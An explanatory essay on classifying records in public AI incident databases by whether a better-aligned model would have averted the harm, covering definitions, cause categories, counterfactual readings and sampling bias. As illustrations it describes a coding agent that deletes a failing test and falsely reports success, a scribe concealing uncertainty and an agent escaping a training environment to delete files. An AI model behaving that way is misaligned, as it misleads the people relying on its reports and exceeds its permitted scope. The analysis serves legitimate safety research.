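# Classifying AI incidents by whether better model alignment would have prevented them

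## AI incident records and the question asked of them

An AI incident is an event in which, according to a public report, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to harm. Several organisations keep open databases of these incidents, which now contain thousands of entries. Researchers can use these records to estimate how much of the harm better model alignment would have prevented. Roughly, a model is aligned if it tries to do what a specified person or body wants.

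Incident 1695 in the AI Incident Database is a recent example. An Australian patient agreed, at her first appointment with a urologist, to let an AI scribe transcribe the conversation. The scribe reportedly put a false claim in her medical record that she used psychedelic mushrooms. A better-aligned model probably would not have prevented this if the scribe misheard and was otherwise trying to write down what the two people said. A more accurate model would have helped, and so would a doctor who checked the note. But if the model had some internal sign that it had not understood the audio and wrote a confident sentence anyway, it did something that neither doctor nor patient wanted, and alignment would have mattered. Readers cannot tell from a news story about a wrong transcript which of the two happened.

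For other entries, whether better alignment would have prevented the incident depends on whose wishes the model should follow. In incident 1696, a man in Florida allegedly used "nudification" tools to make and distribute sexual images of a former neighbour. In incident 1691, a man who stabbed three five-year-old boys in Zürich had reportedly used ChatGPT to plan the attack. A model that does whatever its user wants would have helped both men. A model that follows its developer's rules might have refused to help plan the stabbing, but the maker of a nudification tool presumably has no rule against nudification.

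### What counts as an incident

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, published a definition of an AI incident in May 2024. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights or other legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet done so.

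The AI Incident Database (AIID) defines an incident differently, as any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The definition includes "alleged" because the editors record public allegations and do not rule on them. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) classifies a case as near harm if a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, because something outside the system prevented the injury, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. The guide also counts a voice-cloning scam that a bank employee stops just before the victim transfers the money. Under the OECD's wording, that event would seem to be only a hazard, so the same scam can be an incident in one collection and not in another.

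The AIID has a separate category, the "issue", for harms that have yet to occur or come to light. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed it after a backlog of such reports had built up. The paper's example is facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians, about which the database had at least nine reports but no known misidentification. One could say that the system's mere existence violates rights to privacy and non-discrimination. But Palestinians might also argue that removing the cameras would leave in place the harms that the checkpoint's human operators impose. In that case the event fails the requirement that an incident would not have happened without an AI system. This rule tends to keep harm that an institution would do anyway out of the incident record.

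That requirement is a version of the but-for test: a factor caused a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. Editors at the AIID ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The question about alignment has the same form, except that the coder imagines the system better aligned rather than absent. The two questions can have different answers. A scam that relies on a deepfake would not have happened in that form without the generator, so it belongs in the database. Yet the generator may have done exactly what its user asked, in which case aligning it more closely with its user would not have prevented the scam.

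### Three public records

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a tax-exempt organisation, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened to the public in November 2020. Anyone may submit a report, usually a news article. Human editors either attach it to an existing incident or write a new entry. A report of a later lawsuit over the same event is therefore added to the existing incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,460 incidents and 5,866 submissions in the database. The database's leaderboard credits lead editor Daniel Atherton with 3,336 reports, more than half of all submissions.

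The OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is largely automatic. An OECD expert group develops it, with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. A news-monitoring platform called Event Registry groups articles about the same event and passes on the events that involve AI, about 1,000 a day. A small language model (GPT-4o mini) discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one (GPT-4o) sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label among its articles. The OECD says it does not independently verify the information.

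AIM is much larger than the AIID, with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards by Mengesha and colleagues' count, but it does not necessarily hold six times as many distinct harms. AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, so an event that returns to the news months later because of a court case may get a second entry. Its filters also let through articles about trends that describe no single event.

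Charlie Pownall founded the initiative behind the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) in 2019, according to a note reposted by beSpacific. It began as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes it as independent of government and industry. Anyone can propose an entry through AIAAIC's web form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, and staff check the proposal against a user guide. According to the form, AIAAIC is particularly interested in demonstrable harm and in controversies that secrecy about a system contributed to.

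AIAAIC's scope is broad. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) notes that it covers job displacement, environmental damage and misleading marketing, and reports that it held 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares definitions of an incident, and AIAAIC's is odd in requiring an event "that becomes public", so it excludes any harm that nobody hears of.

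In practice the other two records have much the same limit, since all three depend heavily on the press. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) observes that the AIID and AIAAIC draw primarily on news and trade media, and AIM starts from news by design. The records also make it hard to identify causes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which proposes a new registry for failures of AI agents, finds that the AIID has only optional fields for autonomy and causes, while AIM and AIAAIC do not explicitly record how an agent's failure came about. Anyone assessing whether better alignment would have prevented an incident therefore has to work out its cause from the reports.

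### Four causes and where they come from

Harm comes from misuse when a person uses the system for a harmful purpose, as in the nudification case. Another example is incident 1697, in which a California police officer reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners. Nothing in the account suggests that the system malfunctioned.

Misalignment is the cause of an incident when the model was able to do what its principal wanted but pursued something the principal did not want. The principal is the person or body whose intentions the model is meant to follow. For example, a programmer tells a coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent, which could fix it, instead deletes the test that exposes the bug and reports success.

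In a capability failure, the system could not do what its principal wanted. The medical scribe is an example if it simply misrecognized the speech. The AIID's guide puts such cases under "failure", a heading broad enough to include the deleted test as well. That breadth is a problem here, though it may be fine for most editorial purposes, because better alignment would have prevented the deletion but not the speech recognition error.

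A cause is structural when the system works as its operator intends and the problem lies in incentives, institutions or the deployment setting. The AIID mentions a "flash crash" in which a trading algorithm caused billions of dollars to change hands. If each firm's program traded as the firm wished, and the crash came from the programs reacting to one another, aligning any one of them more closely with its owner would not have helped.

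The first three causes come from a talk called "Current work in AI alignment", in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano divided AI risk into misalignment, misuse and incompetence. The forum post *Compiling resources comparing AI misuse, misalignment, and incompetence risk and tractability* (Peter4444, 2022) summarises the division. A misaligned AI does not try to do what we want. A misused AI does what someone wants, but that person may be hostile or incompetent. An incompetent AI tries to do what we want but fails, perhaps because it is unreliable or understands humans poorly.

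Both were concerned with existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably final, where incompetence looked like the least worrying of the three categories. Peter4444 suggests, without much confidence, that nobody would use a sufficiently incompetent AI because it would be obviously useless. This fits everyday incidents less neatly, since the scribe was good enough for a urologist to adopt and still invented drug use. Incompetence may account for a good deal of ordinary harm even if it seems to add little to the risk of extinction.

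In 2019, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe added a third category, structure, to the older pair of accident and misuse. A commenter quotes their central passage under a 2023 post by the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask how a technology changes the environment in which people act. It may blur the line between attack and defence, set private gain against public harm, or make a competition look winner-take-all. They call this perspective structural because it concerns what social scientists call structure, while the other two concern agents.

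### Krueger's objection and the replies

Krueger thinks that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse is harmful. In his view, most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change, and he expects reckless or negligent deployment unless regulation prevents it. He argues that calling the result an accident absolves the people who researched, developed or deployed the technology, even though they should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. Calling it misuse suggests that someone intended the harm, and he thinks almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Neither term covers the many people who, in his view, will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. He later clarified that he objected mainly to the dichotomy and less to either term alone.

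Many commenters dispute what "accident" means. John Wentworth associates the word with industrial accidents, where a painfully obvious risk went unmitigated. Steven Byrnes notes that the American president's commission on Three Mile Island had "accident" in its title and still assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah points out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds to him as if no particular person or organisation had done wrong. Krueger conceded that this was a good point, but worried that the alternative would lead people to conclude that developers need only be more careful, and to overlook the incentives that push developers to be less careful.

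Byrnes also defends the distinction behind the terms, between an AI that does what its designers intended and one that does what they never wanted. Krueger doubts that even this distinction is sound, since intentions are incomplete specifications and a known side effect is not an accident. Byrnes grants that accident and misuse do not cover every case. If two countries at war each deploy an obedient AI and everyone dies in the crossfire, neither AI has disobeyed, and he would not necessarily say that either country misused its AI.

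Rob Bensinger's reply bears on how to code mixed cases. He would classify someone's attempt to become dictator with an AI they cannot control as an accident, because the person's goal makes no difference if they cannot achieve it. Another commenter, zeshen, argues that categories are useful because they point to remedies. In zeshen's comparison with guns, mistaking a real gun for a prop calls for safety protocols, school shootings call for legislation, and war calls for better international relations. Krueger answered that AI is very unlike guns, and that he could not recall a written use of the distinction that had not been counterproductive.

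The argument about connotations probably doesn't need to be resolved, because a cause code does not assign guilt. Krueger's complaint about what the pair leaves out is harder to dismiss. If the scribe misheard, "capability failure" describes the model correctly but leaves out the vendor that sold it and whoever let the note into the record unchecked. A scheme that allows only one cause per incident will miss their role, and so miss a remedy that has nothing to do with the model. For the present question, "accident" has the further drawback of grouping misalignment with capability failure.

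### Why the share matters

David Johnston, replying to Krueger, doubts the view that progress on every other AI risk depends on aligning individual models. To him, solving the alignment problem seems to address accident risk but not structural risk. Reducing structural risk requires understanding which actions are dangerous and stopping people from taking them. An aligned AI might help with that, but only as a means.

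The disagreement is mostly about future systems, so past incidents are relevant evidence but cannot settle it. If alignment is the bottleneck for systems already in use, we should find that aligned models would have prevented a large share of the recorded harm, including some that coders classify as misuse or structural. A small share would count against the claim, though news-based records overrepresent acute, dramatic events relative to the slow, diffuse harm where structural causes are most likely to appear.

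## Deciding what "better alignment" means in the counterfactual

To estimate how much recorded harm better alignment would have prevented, a coder imagines each incident with a better-aligned model. The coder must first specify whose intentions the model should follow, and definitions of alignment often leave that open. For example, *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) counts a system as aligned when it aims to carry out the wishes of its "designers/users". This definition doesn't say whose wishes count when the two groups want different things, as they presumably do when a man asks a chatbot to help him plan a stabbing.

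*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats alignment as a relation between the AI agent, the user, the developer and society. It counts an agent as misaligned if the agent disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, for example by manipulating the user to serve the developer's goals. This suggests three readings of "better alignment". Under the user reading, the model does what the person instructing it wants. Under the developer reading, it follows its developer's stated policy, including its refusals. Under the affected-party reading, it also gives weight to the interests of everyone its actions affect.

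### One fraud under three readings

Suppose a fraudster uses a commercial voice generator to imitate a company's finance director and telephones a junior accountant, who transfers $200,000. This case is invented, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind plan for preventing severe harm, mentions impersonation in scam calls as a misuse that already happens.

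Under the user reading, better alignment would not have stopped the fraud, because the fraudster was the user and the generator did what he wanted. The division of risks in Peter4444's post implies that misuse usually involves a model that is aligned with at least one person. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to their principals but have no commitment to the law. A Lawfare article about the proposal adds that such agents lack the innate fear of punishment that restrains human henchmen, and that they might also be more competent.

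The answer is different under the developer reading if the developer's policy forbids imitating a real person without consent. An aligned generator would then refuse, provided it could recognize what was happening. If the developer has no such rule, the fraud goes ahead. The same fraudster could therefore cause the same loss with two vendors' products, and only one incident would count as preventable, because this reading considers whether the model obeys the policy, not whether the policy is good.

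The developer may also be hard to identify, since a small company can build a voice product on a larger company's model. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a "chain of command" in which a model obeys the deploying platform first, then the developer, then the user. A coder who uses the developer reading should record whose policy they consulted.

Under the affected-party reading, the generator gives some weight to the interests of the accountant, her employer and the finance director, and refuses if it can recognise the fraud. Often it could not, because the fraudster might upload forty seconds of audio and a routine paragraph about an overdue invoice, and a finance director who had lost his voice could make the same request.

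Even when the model can detect the harm, the coder has to decide how much weight a better-aligned model would give to each person's interests. The word "disproportionately" in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* leaves this open. One way to settle it is to use the law. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal only within the bounds of the law, and they argue that aligning agents with law is more legitimate than aligning them with values. They propose this for future agents that match human experts at computer work, but a coder could apply the same standard to a voice generator. Fraud is illegal almost everywhere, and the coder can look up the statute. However, a purely legal standard ignores harm that is lawful.

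*AI Agents and the Law* also calls for loyalty to the principal except where an action would break the law. It holds that an agent falls short of the loyalty the law requires of human agents if it deprives the principal of a benefit by putting its own values above the principal's. A model that fits the affected-party reading would sometimes do this when a user asks for something lawful but harmful. Better alignment under this reading would therefore probably prevent the most misuse, but people are least likely to agree that this reading describes how a model should behave.

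The choice of reading matters much less for the coding agent that deletes a test and reports success. The programmer did not want that, no plausible developer policy permits it, and anyone who later relies on the software is worse off. The readings give different answers mainly when the user wants the harm or the developer gains from it.

Shah and colleagues define their risk areas by the developer's intent, so misuse is harm that a user deliberately causes with the system against that intent. By this definition, the Florida man's use of nudification tools would not seem to be misuse if the makers were content with it. A definition based on the user's harmful purpose includes his case, and a coder can then ask separately what the developer's policy was.

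### Trying and succeeding

Once the coder has chosen a principal, they need a definition of alignment with that principal. Paul Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that he uses "alignment" to mean "intent alignment", the property that an AI is trying to do what you want it to do. He considers an AI misaligned if it is not trying to do that.

Intent alignment is defined by motive, not by skill or knowledge. A new assistant who brings her employer coffee with milk, not knowing that he can't drink milk, is still trying to do what he wants. Likewise, an AI medical scribe that mishears a patient is intent aligned if it was trying to write down what she said.

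Evan Hubinger's forum post *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* adds the missing part in a formula:

intent alignment + capability robustness → impact alignment

An agent is impact aligned if it takes no action that we would judge to be bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic. It is capability robust if it performs well on its own objective, even in conditions unlike those in training. Hubinger defines that objective as whatever the agent appears, from its behaviour, to be optimising for. An agent is intent aligned if it would be impact aligned when pursuing this objective without mistakes.

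If the formula is right, an agent that took a harmful action lacked intent alignment, capability robustness, or both. Much of incident coding consists of working out which. The absence of harm doesn't show that an agent had both properties, because luck or a safeguard may have prevented the harm.

The replies to Hubinger's post show how hard it can be to distinguish misalignment from capability failure. One reviewer imagines a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a catastrophic system, and the reviewer cannot say in what sense this researcher lacks capability robustness. Another commenter expects performance to improve smoothly with more computing power, data and model size, and so expects no clear divide between having the wrong objective and pursuing the right one badly. That is a serious problem for anyone who codes incidents, because the two categories depend on this divide.

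Other definitions of intent alignment require competence. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* defines an intent-aligned agent as one that "reliably acts as its principal intended". A scribe that mishears does not reliably do what the urologist intended, so it is misaligned by this definition but aligned by Christiano's. Two coders who both use the term "intent alignment" could therefore classify the incident differently even if they agree on all the facts.

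Shah and colleagues offer a test that is easier to apply in principle. They classify harmful behaviour as misaligned if it has an intrinsic reason that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor in the system or its training that the system could in principle predict. A factor qualifies if researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to detect it, even if the system can't put it into words. An extrinsic reason is something in the surroundings that the system knew nothing about. For example, a chatbot that jokes about death to someone at a funeral, without having been told about the funeral, has made a mistake rather than shown misalignment.

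Under this test, the scribe's invented sentences are misalignment in Shah and colleagues' sense if a probe could pick them out. They are a mistake if the recording was garbled and nothing inside the model distinguished them from the other sentences. Almost no public incident report contains this kind of evidence. The test is also broad, because it counts flawed training data as an intrinsic reason, and many ordinary errors stem partly from training data.

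### Aligned systems that do harm

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which Rohin Shah raised in the argument about the word "accident", are a good test of the intent definition. An automatic flight-control system called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. On two flights the sensor was wrong, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The pilots had not been properly trained to stop it, and more than 300 people died.

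One can argue that MCAS was aligned. It did what its designers built it to do, for the purpose they had in mind, with false information. An obvious reply is that the designers would have wanted it to ignore a false reading. They would, but that replaces "trying to do what they want" with "doing what they want", and on the intent definition an aligned system can make fatal errors. Another reply is to include the sensor in the system, in which case the system as a whole did not do what anyone intended. This is reasonable too, and it shows that the verdict depends on where the coder draws the boundary. For the present question the boundary should go around the software whose alignment the coder is varying. (MCAS was not AI in the usual sense, but a neural network in the same position could have made the same error.)

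The three readings lead to the same answer here. The pilots, Boeing and the passengers all wanted the aircraft to stay in the air, so aligning MCAS more closely with any of them would have changed nothing. A human co-pilot might have noticed the crew pulling the nose up and concluded that something was wrong. MCAS could not do this, and giving it the ability would have improved its capability rather than its alignment.

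An invented incident that alignment researchers have discussed online raises the more general question of whether every undesired behaviour is misalignment. A navigation app diverts drivers from an icy road, where there have been seven collisions, onto a small county road. For each collision it diverts up to 400 vehicles an hour, which is the county road's capacity, but nobody thought to limit the total, so about 5,000 vehicles take the county road in two hours. The road has no mobile reception, so the app cannot detect the 14-mile traffic jam and keeps sending drivers into it.

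Under the intent definition, the jam is a capability failure because the app was trying to find quick routes, as its users and developer wanted, but could not account for the combined effect of its own diversions. If the app counts as misaligned merely because nobody wanted the jam, then alignment would, by definition, have prevented every incident in which a system malfunctioned, leaving nothing to estimate.

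A harder objection to the intent definition is that it may be unclear what a system is trying to do. Suppose a system infers its user's wishes from her behaviour, makes bad assumptions about how people behave, and ends up entirely wrong about what she wants. It could be trying to serve her and be mistaken, or it could be pursuing something else. The answer seems to depend on how we interpret the algorithm as well as on the algorithm itself. In practice, a coder can ask whether the system had information that contradicted its behaviour and was able to use it. The coding agent did, because the programmer had told it to fix the bug. If the incident report doesn't contain the answer, it is better to code the case as "unclear" than to guess.

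### Harm caused by misalignment and harm that alignment prevents

A coder who decides that misalignment did not cause an incident has not yet decided whether alignment would have prevented it. The Zürich stabbing was misuse, yet a refusal from the chatbot might have averted it. (Whether the attack would have gone ahead anyway is a matter for the but-for test.)

The same applies to some capability failures. An AI scribe with poor speech recognition can still mark a passage as unclear. The urologist may then check the sentence about mushrooms and keep the false claim out of the record. Poor speech recognition caused the error, but a model that was trying to help would have limited the damage.

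The distinction between harm that misalignment caused and harm that better alignment would have prevented does not hold in some cases. A scribe that hid its own doubts was misaligned, so a coder who knows that it did should record misalignment as one of the causes. But often the coder knows only that models of that type can produce a confidence score. The coder can then say that an aligned model would probably have flagged the passage, without claiming to know why this one did not.

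In misuse cases, the distinction between what caused an incident and what could have prevented it partly reflects a change of principal. The voice generator was aligned with its user, the fraudster, so misalignment with the user did not cause the fraud, but alignment with the developer or the victims could still have prevented it. The coder should therefore record both what caused each incident and whether alignment in the stated sense would have averted it. A scheme with only a "misalignment" code will miss incidents that a model could have prevented by refusing or warning.

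Misalignment can also cause an incident that better alignment would not have prevented. For example, a lending model might penalise applicants from one ethnic group, against the lender's wishes, and a loan officer might reject them based on its scores. If the officer would have turned them down anyway, correcting the model would not have got them their loans.

### What the coder holds fixed

The counterfactual should change only the model's alignment. The model's capability, the decision to deploy it, the safeguards around it and the dispositions of everyone else should stay the same, because a coder who lets any of them improve will credit alignment with the effects of that improvement.

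Capability is the easiest thing to forget to hold fixed. The aligned model should have the same hearing, knowledge and information as the actual model. It may refuse, ask a question or express doubt if the actual model was able to do so. If we instead assume that the aligned scribe hears every word, alignment would prevent nearly every error. Extra capability can also change what alignment requires. A commenter on Hubinger's post describes a chess robot that is harmless while it can only look for good moves, but that might drug its opponent's tea if it became able to think of that.

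The deployment decision covers who put the system to work, on what task and with what permissions. If this varies, the coder can argue that a company with better values would never have sold the product, which makes almost any incident preventable by "alignment". That may be true of the company, but it has little to do with the model. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) makes the related point that alignment work addressing only the AI's behaviour leaves the developer's choices untouched. Letting deployment vary can also make alignment look less protective. A hospital might trust an aligned scribe more and use it in more clinics, exposing more patients to its remaining errors. This matters for a forecast, but it should not affect the coding of an incident that has already happened in a particular clinic.

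Safeguards are controls outside the model, such as monitoring, access limits and human approval. Shah and colleagues treat them as a second line of defence that can reduce harm even if the model is misaligned. If the coder imagines both an aligned agent and a monitor that would have caught the problem, the monitor may be what prevents the incident. Shah and colleagues count training a model to refuse harmful requests as a defence against misuse, whereas under the developer reading a refusal that follows policy is aligned behaviour. Either convention is workable, but coders should record a refusal by the model separately from a block by an external filter, since a developer could install the filter without changing the model.

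The coder should hold fixed how other people tend to respond, but not their actions. If their actions were held fixed, no warning could ever help. A doctor who reads her notes would probably act on a flag, while one who signs them unread would probably sign a flagged note too. The coder should also not assume that one refusal would reform the fraudster. The step-by-step test of the incident covers whether he would have switched to another generator.

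Other AI systems also stay as they were in the counterfactual, unless the coder says otherwise. Shah and colleagues define structural risks as harms that arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. Aligning every system at once is a different counterfactual, and it may make some of these harms preventable. In the flash crash, aligning all the trading programs with their owners would still not have helped, but programs that gave weight to everyone's losses might have stopped selling.

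### Why perfect alignment gives an upper bound

Alignment comes in degrees, and nobody can say whether a model that was 20 percent better aligned would have deleted the test. It is easier to imagine a perfectly aligned model with the same abilities. If that model would still have caused the harm, a partial improvement would not have prevented it either. The incidents that perfect alignment would have prevented are therefore the most that any real improvement could have prevented, under the same reading and with everything else held fixed.

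This ceiling applies only to recorded harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that making AI more aligned with its users or designers can increase the risk of misuse. Their main concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning hypothetical systems that surpass humans at virtually every cognitive task. People cannot reliably use such a system to take power unless it does what they want, so the alignment that prevents it from acting against humanity may also make it useful to a would-be dictator. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, though alignment need not do so in principle. They also think a milder version of this tradeoff may apply to today's systems.

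The incident record cannot show this effect. If a voice generator garbles a fraudster's script and the accountant hangs up, there is probably no news story. A generator perfectly aligned with its users would turn some of those failures into successful frauds. So under the user reading, alignment could avert a fair share of the recorded incidents and still increase total harm. The problem is smaller under the affected-party reading, because a model aligned with the victim's interests is more likely to refuse.

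### Face recognisers and ranking algorithms

The models discussed so far could plausibly try to do something. A face recogniser compares photographs and returns a score. If the police arrest the wrong man because his photograph scored highest, it is a stretch to say that the recogniser was trying to do anything to him.

Shah and colleagues extend misalignment to simple decision systems. One of their examples is a system that disproportionately rejects loan applications from minority groups. The intrinsic reason may be that part of the model changes its evaluation according to the applicant's protected status. By the same reasoning, a facial recognition system that confuses dark-skinned faces because its training set contained too few of them might also be misaligned. But if every fault that comes from training data counts as misalignment, few capability failures remain.

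To separate the two cases, it helps to ask the narrower question of whether the system, with the abilities it had, could have done what its principal wanted. The lending model could presumably have assessed applicants without using their ethnicity, so its failure can fairly be called misalignment. The recogniser could not tell the two faces apart, so its error is a capability failure.

For a ranking algorithm, Hubinger's idea of the objective that a system appears to be optimising is more useful than asking what the system is trying to do. Suppose a video site ranks clips by how long people will watch, and a teenager spends her nights watching clips that make her miserable. If the company wanted viewing time, the algorithm is aligned under the developer reading, and better alignment would change nothing. Under the user reading, it may be badly misaligned, at least if she would rather sleep.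 The voice fraud had the opposite result, because there the developer reading could avert harm that the user reading could not. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* also discusses systems that advance the developer's interests at the user's expense, using Gabriel and Keeling's term "Type 4 misalignment".

*Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems* (Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung, 2020) goes further and proposes assessing the value alignment of the whole sociotechnical system, meaning the algorithm together with the people and institutions that use it. This approach suits the wrongful arrest, because a police force that required independent evidence before arresting anyone could have avoided it with the same recogniser. But a coder who takes this approach is changing the deployment and the safeguards in the counterfactual. The coder should record the result separately from the share of incidents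 that aligned models would have averted, since work on the recogniser's objective would not have changed the force's rules for making arrests.

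## Choosing which incidents to count

The share of harm that better alignment would have prevented depends on which incidents the coder counts. Two coders who agree about every incident can still get very different shares if one samples newspaper stories and the other samples programmers' complaints about coding agents. The coder therefore has to choose a database and a range of years, decide whether to include near misses and events during training, and set a rule for when to count one database entry as several events.

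### One entry or many events

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 entries and describes several patterns that make incidents hard to count. Some incidents have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty components entered the process, and hard to say when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. The database has one entry for the whole scandal, but it could just as well have one for each family.

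Other incidents involve repeated failures of the same product. The AIID has separate entries for a Tesla that braked suddenly in a tunnel and for one whose Autopilot mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. But it has a single entry for a US regulator's investigation of Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. News reports often lack the technical details an editor would need to tell such crashes apart.

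Counting individual events instead of entries can greatly change the share of incidents that better alignment would have prevented. Suppose a sample has twenty entries and an aligned model would have prevented four of them, or 20 percent. If one of the other sixteen entries covers sixteen crashes and the coder counts each crash separately, the share falls to 4 out of 35, or 11 percent. If the entry with sixteen crashes is one of the four preventable ones instead, the share rises to 19 out of 35, or 54 percent.

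The AIID records a repeated incident as a "variant" if it has the same system, the same causes and similar harms as one already in the database. Under the proposal by McGregor and colleagues, each later misidentification of a Palestinian by the checkpoint cameras would be a variant of the first, with its own number after a decimal point. According to Atherton and McGregor, a campaign and the events within it may both have entries if both are useful to readers. For example, the database has entries for Russia's use of AI to erode Western support for Ukraine and for a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the Ukrainian president's wife. A coder whose sample includes both a campaign and one of its events may count the same harm twice.

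For the question about alignment, a workable rule is to count harms as one event if the same system caused them in the same way and in the same deployment. The coder would give the same verdict on each harm, so coding them separately would add little. The Dutch scandal then counts as one event, which can later be weighted by the number of families. Crashes with different causes remain separate events.

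### Near misses, tests and training runs

The AIID includes near misses, such as incident 8, in which Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights. Counting hazards as well as incidents in the OECD's monitor would increase the denominator by more than half.

A near miss caused no harm, so it does not belong in the share of harm that better alignment would have averted. It can still show how models fail, and the coder can ask the same questions about it and report the answers separately. But recorded near misses are a skewed sample too, because the AIID usually leaves out events that a system's own safeguard contained, and so it omits most cases in which alignment worked. For example, it may have no entry for a model that refused to take part in a fraud.

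Events during training and testing also need a rule. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for cases from 2025 in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found twelve matching entries. Three were reports of safety tests that had drawn dangerous answers out of a chatbot. These tests showed what a chatbot might say to a vulnerable person, but they presumably harmed nobody. But an agent that gets out of a training environment and deletes a stranger's files has harmed someone. The simplest rule is to count a training or testing event if it harmed someone outside the exercise, and to list the others separately.

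### Which years

A long period gives the coder more incidents but mixes different technologies. When Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined the AIID in May 2024, Tesla was the deployer in 39 of its 657 incidents and OpenAI in 20. A sample from all years will therefore include a fair number of older driving and ranking systems, and the share of its incidents that better alignment would have prevented may be a poor estimate for current language models.

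The records also change. The AI Incident Database describes its entry criteria as adaptive and keeps adding to its rules for accepting or rejecting reports, so early and late entries may have passed different tests. The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the different method its monitor used before November 2024. Press coverage shifts too. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts the monitor's stories into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage while others come and go or decline. If deepfakes crowd out other stories for a year, the share averted under the user reading will probably fall even if nothing else has changed.

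Records for recent months are always incomplete, because many stories appear long after the event. Mengesha and colleagues therefore wait three months after the end of their study period before running the search. The coder should also check which date an entry gives. AIID editors use the date of the event if they know it, but may fall back on the date of a court filing or, as a last resort, the date of publication.

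### What the press and developers leave out

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a funnel. Somebody must be able to detect the harm and recognise that AI caused it. A record must survive and reach someone who reports it, and the report must then be picked up for the database and judged to fit the definition. If half of the harms that reached each of these six stages passed it, fewer than 2 percent of all harms would get into the database.

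Incidents do not all have the same chance of being recorded. A chatbot's shocking answer to an American user can go viral, and a regulator will investigate a fatal crash. Mengesha and colleagues contrast these with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem.

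Who submits reports also affects which incidents a database includes. Agarwal and Nene found that four named people had submitted about half of the AIID's incidents, and that its most common sources were American and British news outlets, with *The Guardian* first. In AIAAIC, 47 percent of entries listed only the United States as the country. Some AIAAIC entries, such as one about scientific journals that published papers with AI-written introductions, would not meet the OECD's definition of an incident.

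It is hard to be sure whether these selection effects raise or lower the share of incidents that better alignment would have prevented. Deepfakes of celebrities and frauds with sympathetic victims make good news stories, and under the user reading alignment prevents few of them. The press rarely covers a coding agent that ignores an instruction and wastes a programmer's afternoon. Press-based records therefore probably understate misalignment, at least the undramatic kind, but they also understate slow structural harm, so the two errors partly offset each other.

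Developers know about many events that journalists never hear of, but they choose what to publish. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. As of May 2026, Google had not released a comparable figure for Gemini. A coder who relied on company disclosures would find a problem at OpenAI and nothing at Google, but the difference may reflect only OpenAI's greater openness. Mandatory reporting doesn't solve this yet, because California's frontier AI law and New York's, which applies from 2027, cover only a few large developers and the most serious kinds of events. Neither law requires the reports to be public.

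A disclosure can also distort a count once it is entered in a database. One of the AIID's twelve entries on chatbots and self-harm came from an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and only six concerned individual people. A language model estimated that the twelve entries involved between 10,014 and 110,025 harms in total, nearly all of them from the OpenAI entry and another about harmful chatbot personas.

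Duplicates also inflate counts in the OECD's monitor. The same search there returned 77 matches for 2025, but three cases remained after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and stories about general trends.

### Searching for misalignment

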